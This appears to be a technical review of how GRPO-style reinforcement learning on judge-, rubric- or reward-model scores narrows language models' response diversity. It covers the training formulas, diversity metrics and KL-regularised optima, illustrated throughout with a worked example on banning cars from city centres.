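# Loss of Response Diversity in Group-Sampled Reinforcement Learning on Subjective Objectives

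## How group-sampled training works and what makes an objective subjective

Group-sampled reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write several answers to one prompt, scoring them, and updating the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Its most widely used form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), began as a method for mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers now also apply it to stories, advice and general conversation, where the score depends on taste or opinion. On these tasks it can reduce response diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in content, viewpoint, style or framing. Other names for this loss include diversity collapse, mode collapse and homogenisation.

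Suppose the prompt is "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" and the model writes eight answers. Three recommend a phased ban with exemptions for residents and deliveries, two want a full ban, two oppose any ban, and one digresses into the history of trams. A second language model, acting as judge, scores each answer from 1 to 10. The phased-ban answers get 8, 7 and 7, the full-ban answers 6 and 5, the answers against a ban 6 and 4, and the tram answer 5. The training program then adjusts the first model to make text like the phased-ban answers more probable and text like the low-scoring answers less probable.

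Losing the tram history does no harm, but losing the answer that got a 4 matters because many reasonable people oppose such bans. After enough rounds like this one, a user who asks the question may never see their case. The marks are invented, but the setup is ordinary. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which a fixed judge model marks every answer from 1 to 10. Unlike in the example here, that judge also saw a reference answer, and each group held four answers instead of eight.

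### What the model is before reinforcement learning starts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the standard treatment, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, lay out, the model is a "policy" and each token is one action. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

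$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's output distribution for that prompt is the set of all possible answers and their probabilities. The distribution narrows when probability that was spread over many kinds of answer becomes concentrated on a few.

To produce an answer, the software usually draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Temperature also matters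 during training, because near-identical answers leave little to compare. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a temperature of 1 for the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 for the second, where higher values produced incoherent text.

A base model, trained only to predict text, may continue the car question with more questions from the same imaginary survey. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a common order of post-training stages in unusual detail, for a family of fully open models. First, the model learns to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. (For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the better answer in each pair came from a large Qwen model and the worse from a much smaller one.) Reinforcement learning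 comes last.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using fine-tuning and GRPO to train separate specialist models, and then training a single model to match the output distributions of more than ten of them. In all these recipes, the model has already learned from selected answers by the time GRPO begins, and that earlier training may also have narrowed its range of responses.

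### The GRPO procedure

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. One round begins when the current model samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt. The size of the group varies: DeepSeekMath used 64 and DeepSeek-R1 used 16, while *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained Olmo 3 through all three stages, used 8. A scoring system gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the answer's advantage:

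$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the car example the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.22, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Phased ban | 8 | +1.63 |
| Phased ban | 7 | +0.82 |
| Phased ban | 7 | +0.82 |
| Full ban | 6 | 0 |
| No ban | 6 | 0 |
| Full ban | 5 | −0.82 |
| History of trams | 5 | −0.82 |
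| No ban | 4 | −1.63 |

An answer marked 6 has an advantage of zero in this group but would have a positive one in a weaker group, because the advantage depends only on how the answer compares with the others. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, and that every advantage is zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps when the marks are close together.

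Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. For token $t$ of answer $i$ the training program computes a clipped score:

$$s_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the group was sampled. The clip limits the size of each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a good answer has become 1.2 times as probable as before, pushing it higher brings no further gain. The program averages the scores over the tokens of each answer, which gives one number $\bar{s}_i$ per answer, and then adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity as large as possible on average over the prompts:

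$$\frac{\bar{s}_1 + \dots + \bar{s}_G}{G} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. A larger KL weight $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Only this term pulls the model back towards its earlier spread of answers, whereas the reward term alone concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers.

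In practice, the KL penalty is often weak. DeepSeekMath set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001 in its first stage and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. Olmo 3 dropped the penalty because this allows freer updates and did not destabilise training, and it also dropped the division by the standard deviation. "GRPO" therefore refers to several variants, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

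The older standard method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It uses the same clipping and also penalises drift from a reference model, but it computes advantages using a separate value model, or critic, which is trained to predict the remaining reward from a partial answer. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward normally arrives only at the final token. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the group's average reward, so it measures each answer against the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

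### Where the score comes from

The formula does not depend on how the scoring system arrives at $r_i$. For mathematics and programming, the reward can be verifiable, which means an automatic check produces it. The Olmo 3 training program runs code against test cases. For mathematics, it compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, so two different derivations of the right answer earn the same reward.

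Open-ended requests have no such check because, according to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), success on them is ambiguous and has several dimensions, and many different outputs may be valid. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a distribution with several peaks, each a desirable way of answering. An objective is subjective when reasonable people who have all the facts still disagree about which answer is better, as they do over prose style, helpful tone or the fair treatment of a moral question. Some objectives are hard to verify without being subjective. For example, it may take an expert to decide whether a paragraph of medical advice is accurate, but experts will mostly agree. Many training sets contain both kinds of objective.

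Developers have three main ways to get a number out of such cases. The oldest is a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the preferred one. Its score $R$ has to fit the rule

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If 60% of annotators prefer the phased ban and 40% the full ban, the phased ban simply gets the higher score, and the size of the minority survives only in the size of the gap. The "someone" need not be human. For the helpfulness reward model of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept the 66,000 pairs on which it saw a clear difference. Close calls, where one might expect much of the legitimate disagreement to lie, dropped out.

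A second option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score answers without special training for the task. Olmo 3 used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to give chat answers a quality score between 0 and 1, sometimes comparing them with a reference answer.

The third is a rubric, usually applied by an LLM judge. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics grade several dimensions on a scale and others break quality down into yes-or-no items. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a rubric for each question and sort the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. Hou and colleagues then compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

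$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

with $z_{i,k}$ equal to 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. A rubric looks more neutral than a bare score, but a viewpoint can enter through the criteria. Imagine one for the car question that gives weight 3 to a clear recommendation, 2 to evidence, 2 to the effect on shops and 1 to exemptions for people who need a car. An answer against any ban has no exemptions to offer, so it can reach at most 7/8, however well it argues.

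Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 give a rough and incomplete idea of how common each source is. Verifiable rewards still dominate in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used its reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers. Olmo 3 had a larger share of judged prompts. General chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for its reasoning model and 29% of the 172,000 for its plain assistant. Some of those chat prompts are exam questions with objective answers, but others come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that includes political debates.

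For tasks without a check, recent work has moved from reward models to judges with rubrics. DeepSeek-V4 replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with rubric-guided scoring, in which the same network writes the answers and scores them. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used GRPO to train a story-writing model on an LLM judge's marks for six virtues and ten faults, including predictability. They rejected a trained reward model because it reduces quality to one unexplained number, needs its own training, and becomes outdated as the story-writing model's output changes. The judge's marks are still combined into one number, because GRPO requires it. *EvoRS* (2026) lists many other variants for open-ended tasks, including checklists, penalties and head-to-head comparisons.

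### Where narrowing can occur, and why some of it is wanted

Repeated answers from one model can become alike, so that someone who asks the car question fifty times gets fifty answers recommending a phased ban. A single answer can also lose viewpoints, for example by arguing for the phased ban and leaving out the shopkeepers who object to it. An answer that includes several defensible viewpoints is said to show Overton pluralism. Models from different developers can also converge, so that a user who switches models gets the same opinion in a different layout.

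Diversity can increase within each answer while falling across repeated answers, or the reverse. If the judge favours balanced surveys, training may produce a model that sets out the same four positions every time. Each answer then contains more viewpoints than before, but repeated answers are nearly identical. A model that argues for a single side, picked afresh on each attempt, gives varied answers across attempts, but a user who asks only once sees one side. GRPO acts most directly on diversity across repeated answers, because those are what the group consists of. Diversity within an answer depends on what the judge rewards, and convergence between models depends partly on whether their developers share data, judges and rubrics.

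Training is meant to narrow a model's output somewhat, because a base model's variety includes wrong answers and broken sentences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the diversity lost by removing errors from the rest of the loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured diversity over all the answers, then over only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers, so removing errors explained little of it. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, and most of the loss came from removing errors.

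Nobody can make the second measurement for the car question, because there is no answer key. The judge's mark is the only filter, and it lowers the probability of the tram history and of a competent case against the ban in the same way. The research question is how much of the narrowing under subjective rewards removes bad answers and how much removes good ones that the scoring system happened to rank lower. This raises the practical question of whether a change to the training can keep the good answers without bringing back the bad ones. Most of the experiments relevant to either question involve creative writing and general chat, and far fewer involve contested political or moral questions.

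## How response diversity is measured

Researchers measure response diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt, computing one number from the set and averaging it over many prompts. The measures differ mainly in which differences between answers they count. As a test case, suppose a model partway through training answers the car question eight times. Five answers recommend a phased ban, two recommend a full ban and one recommends no ban. After more training, seven answers recommend a phased ban and one recommends a full ban.

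*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that a diversity score may reflect. Variety is the number of categories present, which here goes from three to two. Balance is how evenly the answers are spread across the categories. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. For example, a phased ban is closer to a full ban than to no ban.

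### Differences in wording

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in the whole set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. "Ban cars slowly" and "ban cars now" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes distinct-n on ten answers per prompt, together with self-BLEU, which scores how much each answer's wording overlaps with that of the other nine. A lower self-BLEU means more diversity.

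Longer texts get lower distinct-n scores because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore proposed Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number one would expect from $T$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

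The correction is small when the vocabulary is much larger than the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a text of 8,000 tokens, EAD divides by about 7,700 instead of 8,000, so it nearly equals distinct-n. On Twitter data, Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell as texts got longer.

Neither measure captures differences in meaning. Eight answers that all recommend a phased ban would score as highly diverse if they used different words. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in stories by Olmo 3. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model uses varied phrasing to express much the same content. Part of the rise in EAD may instead reflect less repetition within each story, because EAD pools all the text and would increase even if the stories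 were no more different from one another. In either case, someone who looked only at wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

### Differences in meaning

The meaning measure in that comparison was mean embedding distance. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

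$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A value near 0 means the answers are almost interchangeable. If two answers with the same recommendation are 0.1 apart and two with different recommendations are 0.3 apart, the value in the car example falls from 0.22 to 0.15.

Average embedding distance does not show which features of the responses vary. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained one story-writing model to increase embedding distance and another to vary genre, tone, style and names. The two models ended with almost the same embedding distance, 0.230 and 0.226 on their scale. But on a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly ten stories covered the available styles, the first model reached 0.24 and the second 0.64. For tone, the scores were 0.36 and 0.67. Embedding distance could also miss differences of opinion, since an answer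 for a car ban and one against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based diversity measures on simulated data and Wikipedia texts. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, did worse than several alternatives on variety, balance and disparity. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and measures its structure, did best overall. Their test sets had 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for groups of 8 or 16 answers.

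Contradiction scores come closer to capturing disagreement. They use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a pair of responses +1 for contradiction, 0 for neither and −1 for implication, and adds up the results. If answers with the same recommendation imply each other and all others conflict, the car example drops from +6 to −14. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead:

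$$D_{\mathrm{NLI}} = 1-\text{average over pairs of }\big(P(\text{implies})-P(\text{contradicts})\big)$$

A score of 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that they are unrelated on balance, and a higher score means that they tend to conflict. Because NLI models train on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Reordering the same argument can therefore change the score. Answers may also conflict over a fact rather than a position. On PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics, the reasoning model still scored above 1, and the researchers could not determine whether it was taking different stances or being incoherent.

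### Counting distinct answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count the answers that a user would find usefully different. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Changing only the character names in a story does not make it different, and changing only the style or tone of an answer generally does not either. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which they selected 1,000 from WildChat and wrote the other 100 to cover random choices, questions with many correct answers, creative writing and subjective questions.

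To apply this rule automatically, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The software compares each answer in turn with a random member of every existing class and starts a new class if none matches. The number of classes among $k$ answers is $\mathrm{distinct}_k$, which falls from 3 to 2 in the car example. For a subjective prompt asking for the best car to get in 2023, the five GPT-4o answers that Zhang and colleagues print all name the same Toyota, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars.

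A count of this kind includes bad answers. In their tests, the small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which gives credit only to new answers and weights each by its quality:

$$\mathrm{utility}_k=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ belongs to a new class and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is a quality score from 1 to 10 based on a reward model, and $p=0.8$ is the assumed chance that the user asks for another answer. Eight equivalent answers that each score 8 give a utility of about 1.9, and eight different ones give 8. GPT-4o scored higher on this measure, with 3.27 against 2.81. However, the reward model's preferences affect the utility, so an unpopular viewpoint may add little.

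Counts also ignore balance: a 5–2–1 split and a 6–1–1 split both contain three framings. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology. With $p_i$ as the share of answers in category $i$, it is the exponential of the entropy:

$$D_S=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Taking the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of categories. Answers spread evenly over three framings give exactly 3, the 5–2–1 split gives about 2.46, and the 7–1 split gives about 1.46. Twice the effective number means twice the diversity, which is not true of entropy itself because it is on a logarithmic scale. Between the 5–2–1 and 7–1 splits, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.38, but this does not mean that diversity falls by more than half.

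Wright and colleagues apply the formula to claims instead of whole answers. They use a language model to split the responses into individual claims, group the claims that imply each other, and compute the diversity of the pooled claims. Pooling combines diversity within answers and diversity across them, so eight identical answers that each cover four positions would get the same score as eight one-sided answers spread evenly over those positions.

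Small samples cause a further problem. If a model argues against the ban 10% of the time, eight answers will all miss that view in 43% of cases, so its absence after training may be chance. Wright and colleagues estimate how much of the model's output distribution belongs to categories already seen:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{f_1^2\,(n-1)}{n\,\big(2f_2+(n-1)f_1\big)}$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of categories seen exactly once and exactly twice. The 5–2–1 split gives 0.90 and the 7–1 split 0.875, which leaves about a one-in-eight chance that the next answer brings a framing not yet seen. Before comparing models, they discard claims at random until every sample has the same coverage. Sampling settings matter as well: Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, so their counts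 are not directly comparable.

The Vendi Score gives an effective number without requiring categories. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, one fills a table with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides by the number of answers, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. (Eigenvalues show how strongly the similarities concentrate in a few independent directions.)

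$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves the link with the category-based measures. If answers have similarity 1 when they give the same recommendation and 0 otherwise, the first car sample again scores 2.46. Raising the similarity between different recommendations to 0.7 lowers the score for the same sample to about 1.69, so the result depends heavily on the choice of similarity function. For the Olmo 3 stories, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of a possible 16. Karouzos and colleagues computed it from the same embeddings as the mean distance, so, as they note, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

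### Which viewpoints are present

None of these numbers shows which viewpoint has disappeared. If the one answer against the ban were replaced by a digression about trams, the effective number for the 5–2–1 split would still be 2.46. A model can lose much of its range of perspectives while its answers remain statistically spread out. Karouzos and colleagues call the statistical spread that their measures capture distributional diversity, and they distinguish it from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives.

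One remedy is to label the position each answer takes and report the distribution of positions. In the car example, the shares for a phased ban, a full ban and no ban go from 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% to 87.5%, 12.5% and 0%. Researchers can also compare this distribution with a target, such as survey results. Suppose 40% of residents want a phased ban, 30% a full ban and 30% no ban. Half the sum of the absolute differences, a standard distance between distributions, rises from 0.225 to 0.475. The choice of target is open to dispute, because matching the public would mean that a view held by 2% of people appears in only about 2% of answers.

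Coverage of a reference set avoids that problem. This is different from the statistical coverage that Wright and colleagues estimate. The researcher lists the perspectives that ought to appear and reports the proportion that do. The list might include shopkeepers, disabled drivers, bus passengers and people who live beside busy roads. The proportion measures Overton pluralism when it is calculated for a single answer, and diversity across answers when it is calculated for a group. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos do the equivalent for stories, with fixed lists of nine genres, three styles and three tones. Before they trained a Llama model, ten of its stories covered 21% of the genres on average, or about two. A perspective counts the same whether it appears in one answer or in all of them, and coverage misses anything that isn't on the list.

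### Separating good answers from bad

Quality-filtered diversity is the name for Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of all answers with the correct ones alone. They use embedding distance, written $D_a$ for the full set and $D_c$ for the correct answers. The share of the loss that counts as genuine narrowing is then

$$\frac{\text{fall in }D_c}{\text{fall in }D_a}$$

The share was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the first set of programming problems and under 10% for the second. The base model makes more mistakes, so there are fewer correct answers to compare. On school mathematics, it got about 8.5 of 16 right, while the trained models got about 15. Yet its correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7, compared with 1.3–1.6 for the trained models' larger sets.

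On subjective tasks, which have no answer key, researchers can filter answers by a judge's mark, but the result may be circular. In the original group of eight car answers, the only ones with marks of 7 or more recommended a phased ban. With a threshold of 7, the "good" answers would contain only one framing both before and after training, so the measure would miss the loss of every other view. A fairer filter would have to assess an answer's competence separately from whether the judge prefers its conclusion.

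### How the right measure depends on the task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that no single notion of diversity suits every prompt. They sort tasks into eight categories and define a meaningful difference for each:

| Task | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing; answers should agree |
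| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a die | Another outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | Number of divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable, low-energy room | Another method |
| Encyclopaedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
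| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

The choice of definition affects both the answers models give and the measured trade-off between diversity and quality. When Jain and colleagues used general instructions to be diverse on questions with one correct answer, models gave two different answers on average. With task-specific instructions, GPT-4o and two other commercial models gave only one. When the researchers measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, GPT-4o's quality fell sharply as diversity rose. This trade-off nearly vanished when they used task-specific definitions of both.

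For the car question, only differences in view matter, so responses that differ only in their opening sentence should not count as different. The taxonomy does not specify which views to compare. Choosing them still requires a stance distribution or a reference set.

### Agreement with human judgement

Jain and colleagues also compared measures with human judgments. Eleven annotators, who did not see the taxonomy, judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs from GPT-4o were meaningfully different. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the majority verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement. The taxonomy-guided judges are three language models that received the definition for the task.

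| Measure | All tasks | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Taxonomy-guided LLM judges | 0.90–0.94 | 0.67–0.87 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for advice is based on 15 pairs, and recognising a different gift idea is easier than recognising a different moral position. Many of the pairs came from prompts that asked for the differences listed in the taxonomy, which may have helped the judges. The judges did not consistently outperform embedding distance on creative writing, where the annotators agreed least.

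NoveltyBench tested its classifier on 100 pairs and reports an accuracy of 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) object in *I've Seen How This Goes* that agreement with the classifier's labels may show only that two models agree. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies a version of the classifier's rule to mathematical solutions and reports 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

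Khoriaty and colleagues tested their measure on an older benchmark of human writing. The measure uses a base model to compute how surprising each response is given the others, then multiplies this by a coherence score. On the portion of the benchmark most favourable to the measure, it separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings. In parts of the benchmark, each low-diversity set contains five paraphrases of one text, while each high-diversity set contains five separate continuations. This distinction is easier than those most training experiments require.

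The evidence for wording measures comes from short dialogue. Liu and colleagues compared the measures' scores for ten dialogue systems with crowdworkers' diversity ratings. EAD's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 on everyday conversations and 0.65 on film subtitles, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for distinct-n.

Human ratings of diversity also have a weakness, because people tend to confuse variety with quality, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes. This may have affected Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's results. Their raters gave stories from their attribute-trained model 3.87 out of 5 for diversity and stories from a diversity-promoting variant of DPO 2.95, although the DPO stories were slightly further apart in embedding distance. The DPO stories may have scored lower because they covered a narrower range of genres and styles, or because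 almost none of them had a proper ending.

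## Why maximising a reward concentrates probability on few answers

A model trained to maximise a reward can lose response diversity even when the scores are accurate and training works as intended. In the simplest case, training maximises only the average reward. If one answer to the car question scores higher than all the others, any probability on a second answer lowers the average, so the best possible model gives the top answer every time. It can vary its answer only when several answers tie for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that diversity would be lost even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

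Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. How much diversity it preserves depends on which distribution maximises the penalised objective.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective with the penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The distribution that maximises $J$ takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z$ so that everything adds up to 1:

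$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Because $R(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)}=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

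The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Physicists call $\pi^*$ a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived this form for their own problems in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered much of that work.

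Suppose the model can give only the eight original answers to the car question, each with a probability of 12.5%. The rewards are the judge's marks divided by ten, which range from 0.4 to 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.04. At the optimum, the share of answers recommending a phased ban rises from 37.5% to 98.8%, and the single answer with a mark of 8 has 85% of the probability. Answers against any ban fall from 25% to 0.6%. The objective therefore favours one particular answer, and even the other two answers with the same recommendation fall from a combined 25% to about 14%.

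Training pushes the model towards $\pi^*$, although real runs stop before they reach it, and a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt may be unable to match it everywhere. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that following the gradient of $J$ is the same as reducing the KL divergence between the model and $\pi^*$. They conclude that a model can lose diversity without any failure of exploration or optimisation, because a less diverse distribution can be the correct solution to the problem that developers set.

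### Reward gaps and ties

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$ and leaves their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen and colleagues draw two conclusions from this ratio. One is that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher, then with $\beta=0.001$ that answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

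The other conclusion is that two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, because the exponential equals 1. If the reference model recommends a phased ban fifteen times as often as no ban, and the judge scores both equally, the odds at the optimum are still fifteen to one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because a good but rare answer stays rare. However, the imbalance comes from earlier training, and reinforcement learning only fails to correct it.

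Ties matter most with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. Reward models produce decimal scores that are almost never equal, so the exponential effect of score differences dominates. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 will produce both ties and differences.

A rare answer can become more likely than a common one if its extra reward exceeds $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds favouring the common answer under the reference model. For odds of fifteen to one, the extra reward must exceed 2.7 when $\beta=1$ but only 0.11 when $\beta=0.04$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rare one with a reward of 1. The rule predicts that the two are equally likely only at $\beta\approx0.132$, and in the simulation the rare answer overtook the common one between 0.15 and 0.10.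 Lowering $\beta$ therefore shifts probability from answers the reference model already tended to write towards answers with higher rewards.

### When raters disagree

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A, a phased ban, and 45% prefer answer B, a full ban. A reward model that follows the preference rule introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, has to satisfy $\sigma(R_A-R_B)=0.55$. This gives

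$$R_A-R_B=\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx 0.20$$

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the odds at the optimum are the raters' own odds raised to the power $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the share of A at the optimum for this split and two others.

| Raters preferring A | Reward gap | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.04$ |
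|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 73% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | 99.996% |

With $\beta=1$, the model gives each view as often as raters prefer it. But with $\beta=0.04$, the value used in DeepSeekMath, a view that 45% of raters prefer appears in fewer than one answer in a hundred, even though the reward model has learned the split exactly.

These figures depend only on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. GRPO rescales rewards when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the table does not predict the result of any particular GRPO run.

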